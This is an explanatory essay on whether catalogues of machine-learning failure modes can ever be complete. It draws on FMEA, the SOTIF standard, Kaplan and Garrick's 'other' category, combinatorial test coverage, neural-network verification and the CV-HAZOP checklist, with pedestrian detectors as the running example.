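# Whether any catalogue of machine-learning failure modes can be complete

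## What a failure-mode catalogue is and what "complete" could mean

A failure-mode catalogue is a published list of the ways in which machine-learning systems fail or cause harm. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. Engineers judging whether such a program is safe often start from a catalogue and check whether their own system could fail in each of the ways listed. They cannot tell from the list itself whether anything is missing. Whether a catalogue can be complete depends in part on what "complete" means, and people use the word in several different senses.

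Catalogues differ considerably in how specific their entries are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists twelve failure modes, meaning distinct ways in which a system or one of its parts fails to do what people require of it. They range from drift in the input data to AI agents (programs that act on their own through software tools) crossing the boundaries of a test environment. Each entry includes typical causes, warning signs and controls. Other catalogues list only broad categories, such as "lack of robustness", while some have entries for single road conditions.

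### One row of a worksheet

Pan and colleagues call their table an AI-FMEA, after failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a worksheet method that engineers have used on the space shuttle and in American nuclear plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe it in seven steps. Analysts list what a component has to do. For each function they write down the ways in which it could go wrong, which are the failure modes. Each failure mode then gets an effect, with a score from 1 to 10 for severity; a cause, with a score for how likely it is; and the controls that might detect it, with a score for detection. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, and the analysts work out actions for each failure mode, highest numbers first. (For the product to rise with the danger, a high detection score has to mean that the failure is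 hard to catch. Rismani and colleagues print that scale the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

Here is one row for a pedestrian detector in a car, without the scores:

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect every pedestrian close enough to matter for braking | The detector misses a child | The car does not brake and hits the child | Too few children in the training images | Add images of children before release; check the camera against a second sensor on the road |

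The actions come from *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022), where an FMEA-like table for a pedestrian detector addresses missed detections with a balanced training set at design time and a comparison of sensor data in operation. The child comes from experiments in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026). With fog set to 50 percent and five runs for each type of pedestrian, a detector consistently missed children and sometimes detected adults late. The cause in the row is a plausible guess that a real analysis would have to confirm. The word "misses" also needs a definition. Burton's criterion covers a sequence of N images, so missing a pedestrian in one image need not count as a failure.

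The second column contains the catalogue of failure modes, and every column to its right depends on those entries. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) divides FMEA into four stages instead of seven, but it also begins by identifying all "known or potential failure modes".

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses electric scooters as an example of a road user whose arrival developers did not foresee. Many detection datasets contain no scooters, and a detector would generally class the rider as a pedestrian. An FMEA from before the scooters has no row for a rider whom the car expects to move at walking pace. The failure therefore gets no severity score, risk priority number or action, and it is not discussed at the meeting where rows are sorted by that number. A safeguard installed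 for another row may still protect the rider, since, as Abrecht and colleagues note, combining several sensors helps against more than one weakness. But nobody chose that safeguard with scooters in mind or checked that it works for them.

### Hazards without a fault

A detector can miss a child even when nothing in it is broken. The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics, while ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise without such faults. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

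ISO describes these hazards as a chain. A specific condition of a driving scenario (a "triggering condition") activates a "functional insufficiency", which can be a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. The component then produces a wrong output (an "output insufficiency"), which alone or together with others may lead to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle.

Abrecht and colleagues apply the chain to a road sign that requires the car to stop and that its neural network has never seen. The sign is the triggering condition. The network was not trained on similar signs, so it does not recognise this one, and the car does not detect that it should stop. If the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also means stop, the output is wrong but the car still stops. In another example, an adversarial patch (a pattern designed to fool the network) makes the detector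 miss an ordinary stop sign. This case fits the chain but does not fit neatly within the standard, because ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from the standard's scope.

The same wrong output, such as a missed stop sign, can have different causes. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot work on outputs alone, since the remedy for an unfamiliar sign may do nothing against a patch. A road sign can also lead to different wrong outputs. The car may miss a necessary stop or, in an example from ISO, its emergency braking system may mistake the sign for a car ahead and brake on the highway. A catalogue may list triggering conditions, insufficiencies or wrong outputs, and a complete list of one does not guarantee a complete list of another.

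The definitions are also circular, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out. Hazardous behaviour is behaviour that functional insufficiencies cause, and a functional insufficiency is a shortcoming that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A limit of the system therefore counts as a functional insufficiency only once somebody has connected it with a hazard. Until then, ISO calls it a "potential" functional insufficiency. A team could know every technical limit of its detector and still have an incomplete list of insufficiencies.

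### Known and unknown scenarios

We can check a list of failure modes for gaps only after specifying the conditions it covers. In driving, those conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD), which consists of the roads, weather, times of day and traffic in which the makers specify that the system should work. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a vehicle developed for highways, whose failures on mountain roads fall outside the analysis. A narrow domain shortens the list, but the most ambitious systems do not have a narrow domain. ISO's table of automation levels lists the domain of a fully self-driving car as "unlimited".

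ISO then sorts the scenarios that matter for a system by whether anyone knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Engineers can evaluate the known hazardous scenarios one by one and change the design until their probability is acceptable. A catalogue's missing entries would be among the unknown hazardous scenarios. For these, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that developers have to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. The paper also warns that the areas in the usual diagram of these four groups represent the number of scenarios, not how dangerous they are. Shrinking the unknown area therefore does not prove that most of the danger has gone.

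There is also no agreed way to measure the areas. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios. It found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk (the risk that remains after engineers have treated the risks they know about) but contains no metric for how completely a set of scenarios covers the domain. It describes completeness, in the sense of modelling the whole real world, as infeasible but essential for calculating the residual risk, and both claims seem right.

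### Five senses of "complete"

A small example helps to separate the things that people mean by the word. Take a list of four ways in which a pedestrian detector fails:

- it misses children;
- it misses people in fog;
- it misses people when the brightness varies;
- it sees a person and labels them as something else.

The first three entries come from *From Failure to Alignment* and the last from *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022). The list mixes wrong outputs with triggering conditions (the fog and the brightness), as real catalogues do. Suppose also that the car's makers wrote the list first and then logged 20 incidents, each of which fit one of the four entries. We can compare this list with one that adds a fifth entry, "any other incorrect output".

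| Sense | What it requires | Four entries | With the fifth added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Every possible failure falls under some entry | Fails | Passes |
| Literature | The list names every failure that published work describes | Fails | Fails |
| Incident | Every recorded incident fits an entry | Passes | Passes |
| Statistical | The chance that the next failure is of an unlisted kind is small | Unproven | Passes, emptily |
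| Useful | Every entry is specific enough to act on | Passes | Fails |

Logical completeness is easy to achieve. The four entries have no place for a detector that reports a pedestrian on an empty road, but the fifth covers that and everything else. *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, whose method needs a list of failure modes, remarks that one can always add a generic "unknown failure mode". *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reduces the list to a single item, arguing that faults in a machine-learning component can cause only one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. That is true, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which inputs. An entry so broad that almost anything fits it is a catch-all category. It has one legitimate use, in a monitor that reports that something has gone wrong but can't identify what.

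The literature sense of "complete" is more demanding. The list has to name each published failure, so a catch-all does not satisfy it. The four-entry list fails because it omits false positives, which have rows in Burton's table. Someone could add false positives, the electric scooters and every other failure in the journals, but the list would soon be incomplete again. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 200 papers in the preceding two years on failures due to adversarial attacks alone. Even a list of every published failure can lack one that has happened on the road but that nobody has written up.

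The four entries cover all 20 incidents, but how much this shows depends on what the log records. A company that records only collisions will never find a near miss that its list leaves out, and any list would cover an empty log. If the engineers had written their entries after reading the 20 reports, the perfect fit would show only that the entries summarised those reports.

The same 20 incidents are weak evidence for statistical completeness. If a fraction *p* of all failures were of unlisted kinds, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent incidents would be (1 − *p*)^20, which is still about 5 percent when *p* is 14 percent. So at the usual level of confidence, we cannot rule out that about one failure in seven is of a kind missing from the list. Ruling out a share of one in twenty would take 59 incidents in a row that all fit the list. Those incidents would also have to come from the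 conditions in which the car will keep driving, so the count would have to restart if the car moved to a snowier city.

A small *p* is weak evidence of safety by itself. If a system fails once in a million kilometres and a tenth of its failures are unlisted, an unlisted failure occurs once in ten million kilometres. A system that fails a hundred times as often has ten times as many unlisted failures, even if its list misses only one failure in a hundred. Abrecht and colleagues characterise risk as exposure multiplied by severity. By that measure, if one failure in a hundred is unlisted and does a hundred times the harm of each of the others, it accounts for slightly more than half of the total risk.

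This is why Burton's condition for an acceptably safe system does not mention a list. In simplified notation it is

P(*G* | *A*) ≥ *AC*

where *A* stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions, *G* for the guarantees that the system has to meet, and *AC* for the lowest acceptable probability of meeting them. Every failure counts against the left-hand side, whether or not anybody has a name for it. To calculate that side, however, somebody has to know how often each input occurs in the operational design domain, and Burton says that for something as complex as driving nobody can ever characterise this perfectly.

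In the useful sense, a catalogue is complete if every entry is specific enough to act on. A team can act on "misses children" but not on "any other incorrect output". Burton similarly argues that the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too loose until someone has settled what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, and how much of the body another object may hide. This is an odd meaning of "complete", since a list with one specific entry satisfies it, but it helps check the logical, incident and statistical senses, all of which a vague enough entry will satisfy.

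### What the builders claim

People who publish catalogues often call them comprehensive but rarely complete. Abrecht and colleagues describe their list of fourteen safety concerns, which extends an earlier list of nine, as "comprehensive", citing discussions among safety experts. In the same article, they concede that analysis and evaluation will not uncover every undesirable property of a network. These statements are consistent if "comprehensive" means that experts in the field could think of nothing more to add, which is closest to the literature sense of completeness and far from the logical one.

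Siva Kumar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and Harvard, say more directly that their list of deliberate attacks and unintended failures "may not be complete". They call it a "living document" and promise to update it as the community discovers more. They do claim that the list is useful. They wanted "tangible engineering outcomes", and they report that Microsoft changed its software development process as a result, so that all its engineers who build machine-learning systems now have a threat model to work through before deployment.

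## What theory says about listing broad categories and concrete triggering conditions

Siva Kumar and colleagues warn that their list of failure modes may not be complete. They could have made it complete by adding an "everything else" category, but this would not work for a list of concrete triggering conditions, because "everything else" is not a concrete condition.

### Why a finite list can always cover everything

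The argument needs only three steps:

1. Every failure either has a given property *A* or lacks it.
2. Take a finite number of properties, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, as the entries of a list, and let *R* be the set of failures that have none of them.
3. Every failure then has at least one of the properties or belongs to *R*, so a list of *n* + 1 entries covers all failures.

The first step holds even for a vague category like "lack of robustness". Two engineers could disagree about whether failing to detect a child in fog belongs there, but if one of them leaves the case out, it falls into *R*. Vagueness therefore makes people classify cases differently without leaving any uncovered. A more serious assumption is that somebody has already settled what counts as a failure.

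In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) use this argument in a dispute about nuclear power. They define risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear plants, had objected that the real list of scenarios is infinite while any analysis is finite, and that they were worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this point. But each of their scenarios is already a category ("pipe break" includes breaks of many kinds and sizes), so they add one more category, "other", for everything not on the list, which they say makes the list "logically complete".

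They expect the complaint that this is just a logical trick. They answer that analysts can now ask what probability "other" should have, and can estimate it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Analysts always have one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario in "other" has happened yet, because any that had would be on the list.

I think there is a problem with that evidence, which a small example brings out.

 

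Suppose two industries have each run their plants for 1,000 plant-years. The first has had no surprises. The second has had ten, and its analysts added each one to the list afterwards, so both industries now have a count of zero under "other". With a flat prior, which favours no rate over any other, Bayes' theorem gives both industries an expected rate of one unlisted event per 1,000 plant-years, even though the second has averaged one every 100. Adding each surprise to the list keeps the count under "other" at zero whatever the true rate of surprises, so analysts would do better to include past surprises in the prior.

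Kaplan and Garrick also argue that incompleteness cannot count against reactors in particular, because the analysis of any alternative is incomplete too. This argument holds only if the unlisted part is about equally large for each alternative, which is doubtful when one is a familiar technology and the other is a new neural network.

The extra category has the same drawback as "any other incorrect output", because nobody can derive a test from it. A team can test on random scenes, but it could do that without the entry. Kaplan and Garrick themselves count awareness as a safeguard, since a hole in the road is less dangerous to a driver who knows about it. A driver who knows only that there are "other" dangers doesn't know where to slow down. Broad categories also tend to collect many cases. In one experiment, half of all classifications went into a single catch-all category.

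A complete list of categories can be uninformative even without an "other" category. Two yes-or-no questions, such as "Was the input inside the operational design domain?" and "Was the output wrong?", sort every harmful event into one of four classes. But the class of wrong outputs inside the domain contains most of what a safety engineer is looking for, and its name doesn't indicate where to look.

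### Counting the conditions

Now suppose that engineers want to list concrete conditions instead. They describe a road scene by 20 attributes, such as the weather, the time of day and the type of road user, and allow each attribute five values. The number of different scenes is

5²⁰ = 95,367,431,640,625,

or about 9.5 × 10¹³. At one scene per second, testing them all would take three million years.

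This gives a rough measure of the trade-off between covering everything and being specific. If fourteen categories cover all the scenes, they must contain at least 6.8 trillion scenes each on average. Reducing that average to 1,000 would take at least 95 billion entries. A large category can still be useful. "Fog", one of the five values for weather, covers 19 trillion of these scenes, and anybody can write a test for it. But a pass in one foggy scene is weak evidence about the others if the failure also depends on what else is in the scene.

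A common compromise is to test every pair of values. There are 190 pairs of attributes with 25 pairs of values each, which makes 4,750 pairs of values. A single scene contains 190 of these, so the number of tests can be much smaller than 4,750. At least 25 scenes are necessary, because any two attributes have 25 pairs of values and each scene contains only one of them. Fifty scenes are enough, which follows from the known result that 25 scenes can cover all pairs among six attributes with five values each. The 20 attributes can be arranged in a grid of four rows and five columns. In the first 25 scenes, all attributes in the same row get the same numbered value, which covers every pair of attributes from different rows. In the other 25, all attributes in the same column get the same numbered value, which covers the pairs within each row.

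If some value or pair of values makes the detector fail every time, whatever else is in the scene, the failure will occur in at least one of the 50 scenes. The team then has to work out which of the 190 pairs in that scene was responsible. But there are 142,500 combinations of three values, and 50 scenes can contain at most 57,000 of them, or 40 percent. A detector that fails only when fog, darkness and a child coincide may therefore pass. A detector may also pass if it fails on a given pair only one time in ten, or only at a density of fog between two of the five chosen values.

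Combined conditions can also have effects that none of them has alone. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) builds the triggering condition "heavy snow during night-time" from two conditions. Heavy snow limits visibility to 500 metres, sets illuminance between 1 and 2,000 lux and multiplies road friction by 0.8. Night-time sets illuminance below 1 lux, and where the two conflict, the stricter limit applies. This is a sensible way to generate tests, but at night a car's headlights can also reflect off falling snow into its own camera, and none of these limits represents that glare. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues say that the real world contains infinitely many triggering conditions, which people cannot cover manually.

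A catalogue could still be complete in the statistical sense. Most of the 9.5 × 10¹³ scenes may almost never occur. If so, a short list could cover nearly all the failures that happen, unless the rare scenes together make up a large share of driving.

### Attributes that nobody thought of

Both totals depend on the 20 attributes that the engineers chose. Electric scooters would be a sixth value for "type of road user" and would add 95 pairs. None of those pairs appears in the 50 test scenes, but the team's records would still show 100 percent coverage of pairs. Omitting a whole attribute has a larger effect. A twenty-first attribute with five values would add 500 pairs and multiply the number of possible scenes by five. In the tests already done, nobody chose or recorded that attribute's value.

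Abrecht and colleagues argue that, even for a more careful team, listing every relevant attribute is practically impossible in an open world, a setting that changes over time and whose possible inputs nobody can list in advance. They take a single intersection as an example. To plan a car's route across it, engineers need to describe the lanes, signs, traffic lights and other road users. For a camera-based detector, they also need to describe the lighting, the weather, and the colour and texture of every object. The relevant properties therefore depend on the component, and at the level of pixels there are too many combinations for anyone to specify. New kinds of road user, such as scooters, also appear over time, so a list that was complete when it was written could be incomplete a few years later.

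Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, add that people analyse a difficult scene in terms of daylight, weather and the positions of objects, while a network works on pixel values. A scene that is hard for the network may not look hard to a person, and the property that makes it hard may have no name.

In their remedy, engineers first specify the data by named factors, then look for gaps in the raw data with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of images. The autoencoder may turn up variations that nobody named, but it learns from images already collected, so it seems unlikely to produce a scooter if none of them contains one. Willers and colleagues rely on random field testing for unknown and unpredictable problems, which they say teams can identify only "by chance".

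These arguments rest on engineering experience and are not proofs. They are much weaker for a narrow system, such as a network that takes five numbers as input, because its makers can at least list the inputs.

### From nine safety concerns to fourteen

Lists of broad categories can grow too, but it matters whether the new entries describe new problems. Willers and colleagues listed nine "safety concerns" for perception networks in 2020, and Abrecht and colleagues revised the list to fourteen in 2024. A safety concern is a source of functional insufficiencies, so it comes one step earlier in the causal chain than a triggering condition.

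| 2020 list | 2024 list | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution is not a good approximation of the real world | Limited specifiability of the operational design domain; insufficient coverage of that domain; susceptibility to data biases; domain mismatch | Split into four |
| Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time | Kept |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Incomprehensibility | Renamed |
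| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Renamed |
| Unreliable confidence information | Uncertainty quantification challenges | Extended |
| Brittleness of deep networks | Brittleness | Renamed |
| Inadequate separation of test and training data | Leakage in the development cycle | Renamed |
| Dependence on labelling quality | Insufficient labelling quality | Renamed |
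| Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Extended |
| None | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | New |
| None | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | New |

The list grew by five entries, three of which came from splitting one old concern into four. Much of their content was already in the 2020 article, which mentioned biased data, sensors mounted at different angles and the fact that named factors don't fully describe data. Engineers who used the old list already had a heading for these problems, though a less helpful one.

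The two new concerns are more substantial. The 2020 list treated training as a black box, while the revised list includes the choices developers make during training. One such choice is a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) that penalises all mistakes equally, although classifying a person as road is far more dangerous than classifying a bus as a truck. The other new concern is that what developers want, what they specify and what the network does can differ. Two networks can score equally well in training and still have quite different weaknesses. Abrecht and colleagues admit that one could assign part of this concern to systems engineering and leave it off a list about networks.

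Two new concerns in four years are thin evidence that the list is settling down, since there are only two versions, all the authors worked at Bosch, and two of them worked on both lists. Even if the list stopped growing, the triggering conditions would remain open-ended. Electric scooters, for example, fit under "distributional shift over time", which was on the list from the start and which the 2020 article illustrates with new vehicles that look different. An engineer still had to think of scooters specifically.

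### What the theorems prove

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the best known of the computer science results that might seem to settle whether a list can be complete. It concerns Turing machines, which are mathematical models of computer programs with unlimited memory. A machine's language is the set of inputs it accepts. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) states the theorem as follows: for any nontrivial set *S* of languages, no algorithm can decide whether the language of an arbitrary Turing machine lies in *S*. In other words, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

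The theorem is about arbitrary programs, so it does not prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program, and many programs are easy to analyse. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) suggests by analogy that we should expect robustness to be hard to verify for arbitrary neural networks. The paper therefore trains networks to be easier to verify, as programmers can write programs with formal verification in mind.

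A fixed feed-forward network, in which data passes once from input to output, always finishes after a known number of steps. If it accepts finitely many inputs, someone could in principle try them all. There are finitely many greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels, but their number has about 2.4 million digits. Checking such a network for failures is therefore decidable, which means only that some procedure would eventually finish. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) also covers feed-forward networks with real-valued inputs, expressing their properties in a decidable form of arithmetic.

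Computability limits apply again when a network runs in a loop of unbounded length. Bollig's course includes an undecidability result for recurrent networks, which feed outputs from earlier steps into later ones. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports that even networks of width four are Turing-complete when applied repeatedly, so they can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

For feed-forward networks, the obstacle is the amount of computation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but all known methods can take exponentially long to find one or to show that none exists. The networks they studied consist of ReLU nodes, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each node is therefore in one of two states, and a solver that tries every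 case may face 2ⁿ sub-problems for *n* nodes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes.

Their method, Reluplex, tries to split the problem only when it has to. They tested it on 45 networks with 300 ReLU nodes each, from a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five possible manoeuvres. The solver needed about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours to prove one property for 41 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic with checks on the error, so they do not claim that the results are fully sound. Verifying networks with more than a few million neurons is still a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

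Even a much faster solver would need someone to supply the property. In verification, a safety property usually has the form

*x* ∈ *D*ᵢₙ ⇒ *f*(*x*) ∈ *D*ₒᵤₜ

which means that whenever the input *x* lies in one set, the network's output *f*(*x*) lies in another. Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties for the aircraft networks. These amount to a catalogue of ten entries, and the solver could not add an eleventh. A network that satisfied all ten could still give bad advice in a situation that none of them described.

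One could try to replace the list with the single requirement that the output be correct for every input in the domain. For images, this requires defining "correct". Bollig points out that writing down when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and that if we could do it, we probably would not need the network. The aircraft networks are unusual because developers built them to replace a large lookup table that already gave an answer for each situation. Comparing a network with the table in every situation would come close to a complete check, but only if the table was right. Katz and colleagues note that the networks can sometimes do better than the table, so not every disagreement is a failure.

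The solver found counterexamples to two properties, and people decided which of them counted as a failure. In the first case, a network disagreed with the table in a way that simulations had also revealed, and the plan was to retrain it. In the second, 35 networks could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice even though the other aircraft was far away and much slower. People later judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

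### When the same output becomes a failure

That decision can also change after release. Willers and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss will almost certainly not affect safety. If someone installed the same network on a train that needs more than 500 metres to stop, the same miss could kill a person. The new use would create a failure without any change to the network or its output.

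A change in values can have the same effect. Abrecht and colleagues note that wheelchair users are rarer than walking pedestrians and therefore rarer in training data. They also hold that systems that interact with people must not systematically discriminate against groups. Suppose a detector meets its target for average accuracy but finds wheelchair users slightly less often than other people. If the developers then require it to detect both groups equally often, the detector fails the new requirement even though it has not changed.

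This is a good argument against a permanent list, but it does not rule out a complete list for one system, one use and one date. Abrecht and colleagues explicitly assume that the system and its intended use are fixed. That assumption is reasonable during an analysis, but a manufacturer has to repeat part of the analysis whenever the use or the requirements change.

The partition argument still holds after these changes only if the list divides up harms. A list that divides up incorrect outputs can cover all of them and still omit a correct output that somebody uses harmfully.

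### Categories as prompts

Engineers who work with broad categories can reply that they need the categories to show them where to search, not to list every condition. Abrecht and colleagues call their safety concerns a "structuring element" for analysis. They separate changes in the world from a change of camera, although the two concerns overlap, so that engineers notice that they can't control changes in the world. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) similarly offer their classification of safety techniques as a checklist for improving the coverage and diversity of a system's safety measures, while accepting that complete testing is infeasible for images and video.

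This reply seems right, though limited. A team that took "distributional shift over time" seriously could ask every year which new vehicles were about to go on sale, and would have had a good chance of noticing electric scooters before many reached the road. The category "everything else" would not prompt the team to ask that question.

Engineers can also sometimes deal with a whole category without listing its members. Katz and colleagues tested whether small changes to an input could alter a network's advice. Around one input, they found a harmful change of size 0.05 but proved that no change of up to 0.025 altered the advice. That proof covers infinitely many inputs, but only those near the chosen one, and they could prove robustness across all inputs only for small networks. In contrast, a team that wants its detector to recognise scooters needs to know that scooters exist and collect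 images of them.

Some evidence suggests that the wording of a prompt affects what people imagine. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which participants assigned values to extreme outcomes that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". Answers did not differ significantly between "probable" and "plausible", but "surprising" led to different answers. The experiment did not involve machine learning, and people who give different values for an outcome have not necessarily thought of a new kind of failure. It therefore only indirectly supports the idea that better categories would help engineers find missing conditions.

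Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, observe that different ways of structuring the search can produce different sets of risk scenarios for the same problem. Two teams could therefore each work through their categories carefully and still test for different failures.

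## Catalogues derived from a systematic scheme

Engineers who want two teams to arrive at the same list can derive the entries from a fixed scheme. They choose a model of the system and a set of deviations, which are ways any part of that model could depart from what its designers intended. Then they examine every combination of part and deviation. Proponents claim the resulting catalogue is complete by construction, because the number of combinations is finite and the team has examined each one.

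This adds a sixth sense of "complete", completeness relative to a model. It is weaker than logical completeness, since the grid has no cell for a failure that involves nothing in the model. But the entries can be specific, because each one starts from a named part and a named deviation. The grids in this section generate their entries. Grids can also sort risks that people have already collected, as the AI Risk Repository does by entity, intent and timing.

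### Sixteen cells for a pedestrian detector

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) is a widely used scheme of this kind that engineers first developed for chemical plants. Analysts describe each part of a plant by parameters, such as the flow through a pipe, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to get deviations such as "no flow" and "more flow". For each deviation, they ask what it could mean in practice, what would follow and whether that would be dangerous.

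Here is a small grid for a camera-based pedestrian detector:

| Parameter | No | More | Other than | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on the road | The road is unlit at night | Low sun overexposes the image | Coloured lamps change how clothing looks | Street lamps come on well after dark |
| Exposure time | The shutter stays closed and the image is black | A walking person blurs | The exposure jumps between images, which seem to flicker | The image no longer matches the reading from a second sensor |
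| Images sent to the detector | None arrive | Too many arrive and the detector skips some | Images arrive from the rear camera | The person has moved by the time the image arrives |
| Pedestrians reported | The detector misses a child | It reports two people where there is one | It labels a pedestrian as a cyclist | It reports the child after the car needed to brake |

A cell becomes an entry when somebody works out its consequences. For example, "more exposure time" means the shutter stays open longer than the designers expected, so a walking person appears blurred in the image, and the detector may not recognise the blur as a person. A tester can then check for this failure by darkening a test track until the camera lengthens its exposure and pulling a dummy across the road.

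The grid also prompts questions that a team might not otherwise ask. Few people would list a late image as a danger, but a car going 50 kilometres per hour travels about 1.4 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

The grid does not determine what goes into each cell, however. Under "other than" for light, one analyst might write "coloured lamps", another "the shadow of a railing" and another "headlights reflecting off a wet road". All of these are reasonable, and it is not obvious when the cell is full. A team that has visited all sixteen cells may still have missed some of what belongs in each.

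The grid has no row for who is on the road. If someone added one, an analyst would still have to think of electric scooters under the guide word "other than". Each cell changes only one parameter, so no cell covers an unlit road combined with a late image.

### CV-HAZOP

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to computer vision as a whole. The paper modelled the flow of information from a scene to a program's output and divided this model into seven "locations": light sources, the medium the light passes through (such as air), single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm that processes the image.

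Each location has its own parameters. The medium has five: transparency, colour spectrum, texture, wave properties (such as polarisation) and particles. Zendel and colleagues took seven guide words from standard practice and added or adapted ten for vision, five about space and five about time. "Reverse", one of the standard seven, led to the idea of a light source that casts a shadow. "Temporal periodic", one of the ten, led to a lamp that flickers 50 times a second.

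The arithmetic is short. There are 52 parameters across the seven locations and 17 guide words, which makes 884 combinations. At least three people worked through each location, then compared and discussed their results. The analysis took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, and produced 947 entries. Here are three of them in simplified form:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
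|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | It looks uniform | The program cannot match points on it between two images |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | Reflections are larger than expected | The program takes the mirrored scene for a real one |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | The sensor captures less light | Dark details no longer match |

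The list is longer than the grid because one cell can hold several entries, though many cells hold none. "Close" and "remote", for example, mean nothing for the camera's electronics. Zendel and colleagues counted a combination as meaningful only if at least one contributor could interpret it. An empty cell may therefore mean that the combination is impossible or that nobody thought of an interpretation. Under this rule, another contributor can only add entries, so the catalogue depends on the number of contributors as well as on the grid.

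Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that imagination plays a part in their method. They preferred HAZOP to FMEA partly because guide words give analysts "a strong source of inspiration". In their introduction they promise an exhaustive checklist, but in their conclusion they describe the list as not final and invite additions from testing and from systems in use. They would have had no reason to ask for additions if completing the grid had completed the catalogue. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, puts the online checklist at 1,470 entries, but he may have counted them differently from the original 947, so the difference does not reliably measure growth.

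Combinations of deviations are a larger problem. Some entries involve several things at once, since one location covers interactions between objects and one guide word is "as well as". But a systematic search of pairs would have to cover 383,214 cells, because 52 parameters form 1,326 pairs and each pair allows 17 × 17 combinations of guide words. At the original rate of 884 cells a year, the experts would need more than four centuries.

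The model also limits what can count as a hazard. Zendel and colleagues define hazards as circumstances that cause a loss of information. That definition suits their purpose of testing whether vision programs are robust, but no guide word will reveal a harmful use of a correct output, such as identifying a person in order to stalk them.

### Checking test data against the list

Defenders of grids can accept all of this and still argue that a grid makes omissions visible. If an expert's unstructured list leaves out late images, a reader can't tell whether the expert rejected them or never thought of them. A grid has a cell for late images, and anyone can check whether it is empty.

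CV-HAZOP provides evidence for a version of this argument that concerns test data. Zendel and colleagues tried their list on stereo vision, in which a program works out distances by matching points between the images of two cameras. Six experts judged 552 of the 947 entries irrelevant to the task and could not settle another 106 by looking at existing images. That left 289 relevant hazards. The experts then searched three popular data sets for at least one example of each:

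| Data set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even if no hazard appeared in more than one data set, the three together would cover only 167 of the 289 relevant hazards, so at least 122 had no test image in any of them. Many of these involved several light sources, the medium or the sensor. The missing entries are useful because each describes an image that somebody could take. Zendel's thesis describes how he and his colleagues later did something similar when they assembled WildDash, a set of driving scenes from around the world, from images that contain hazards on the list.

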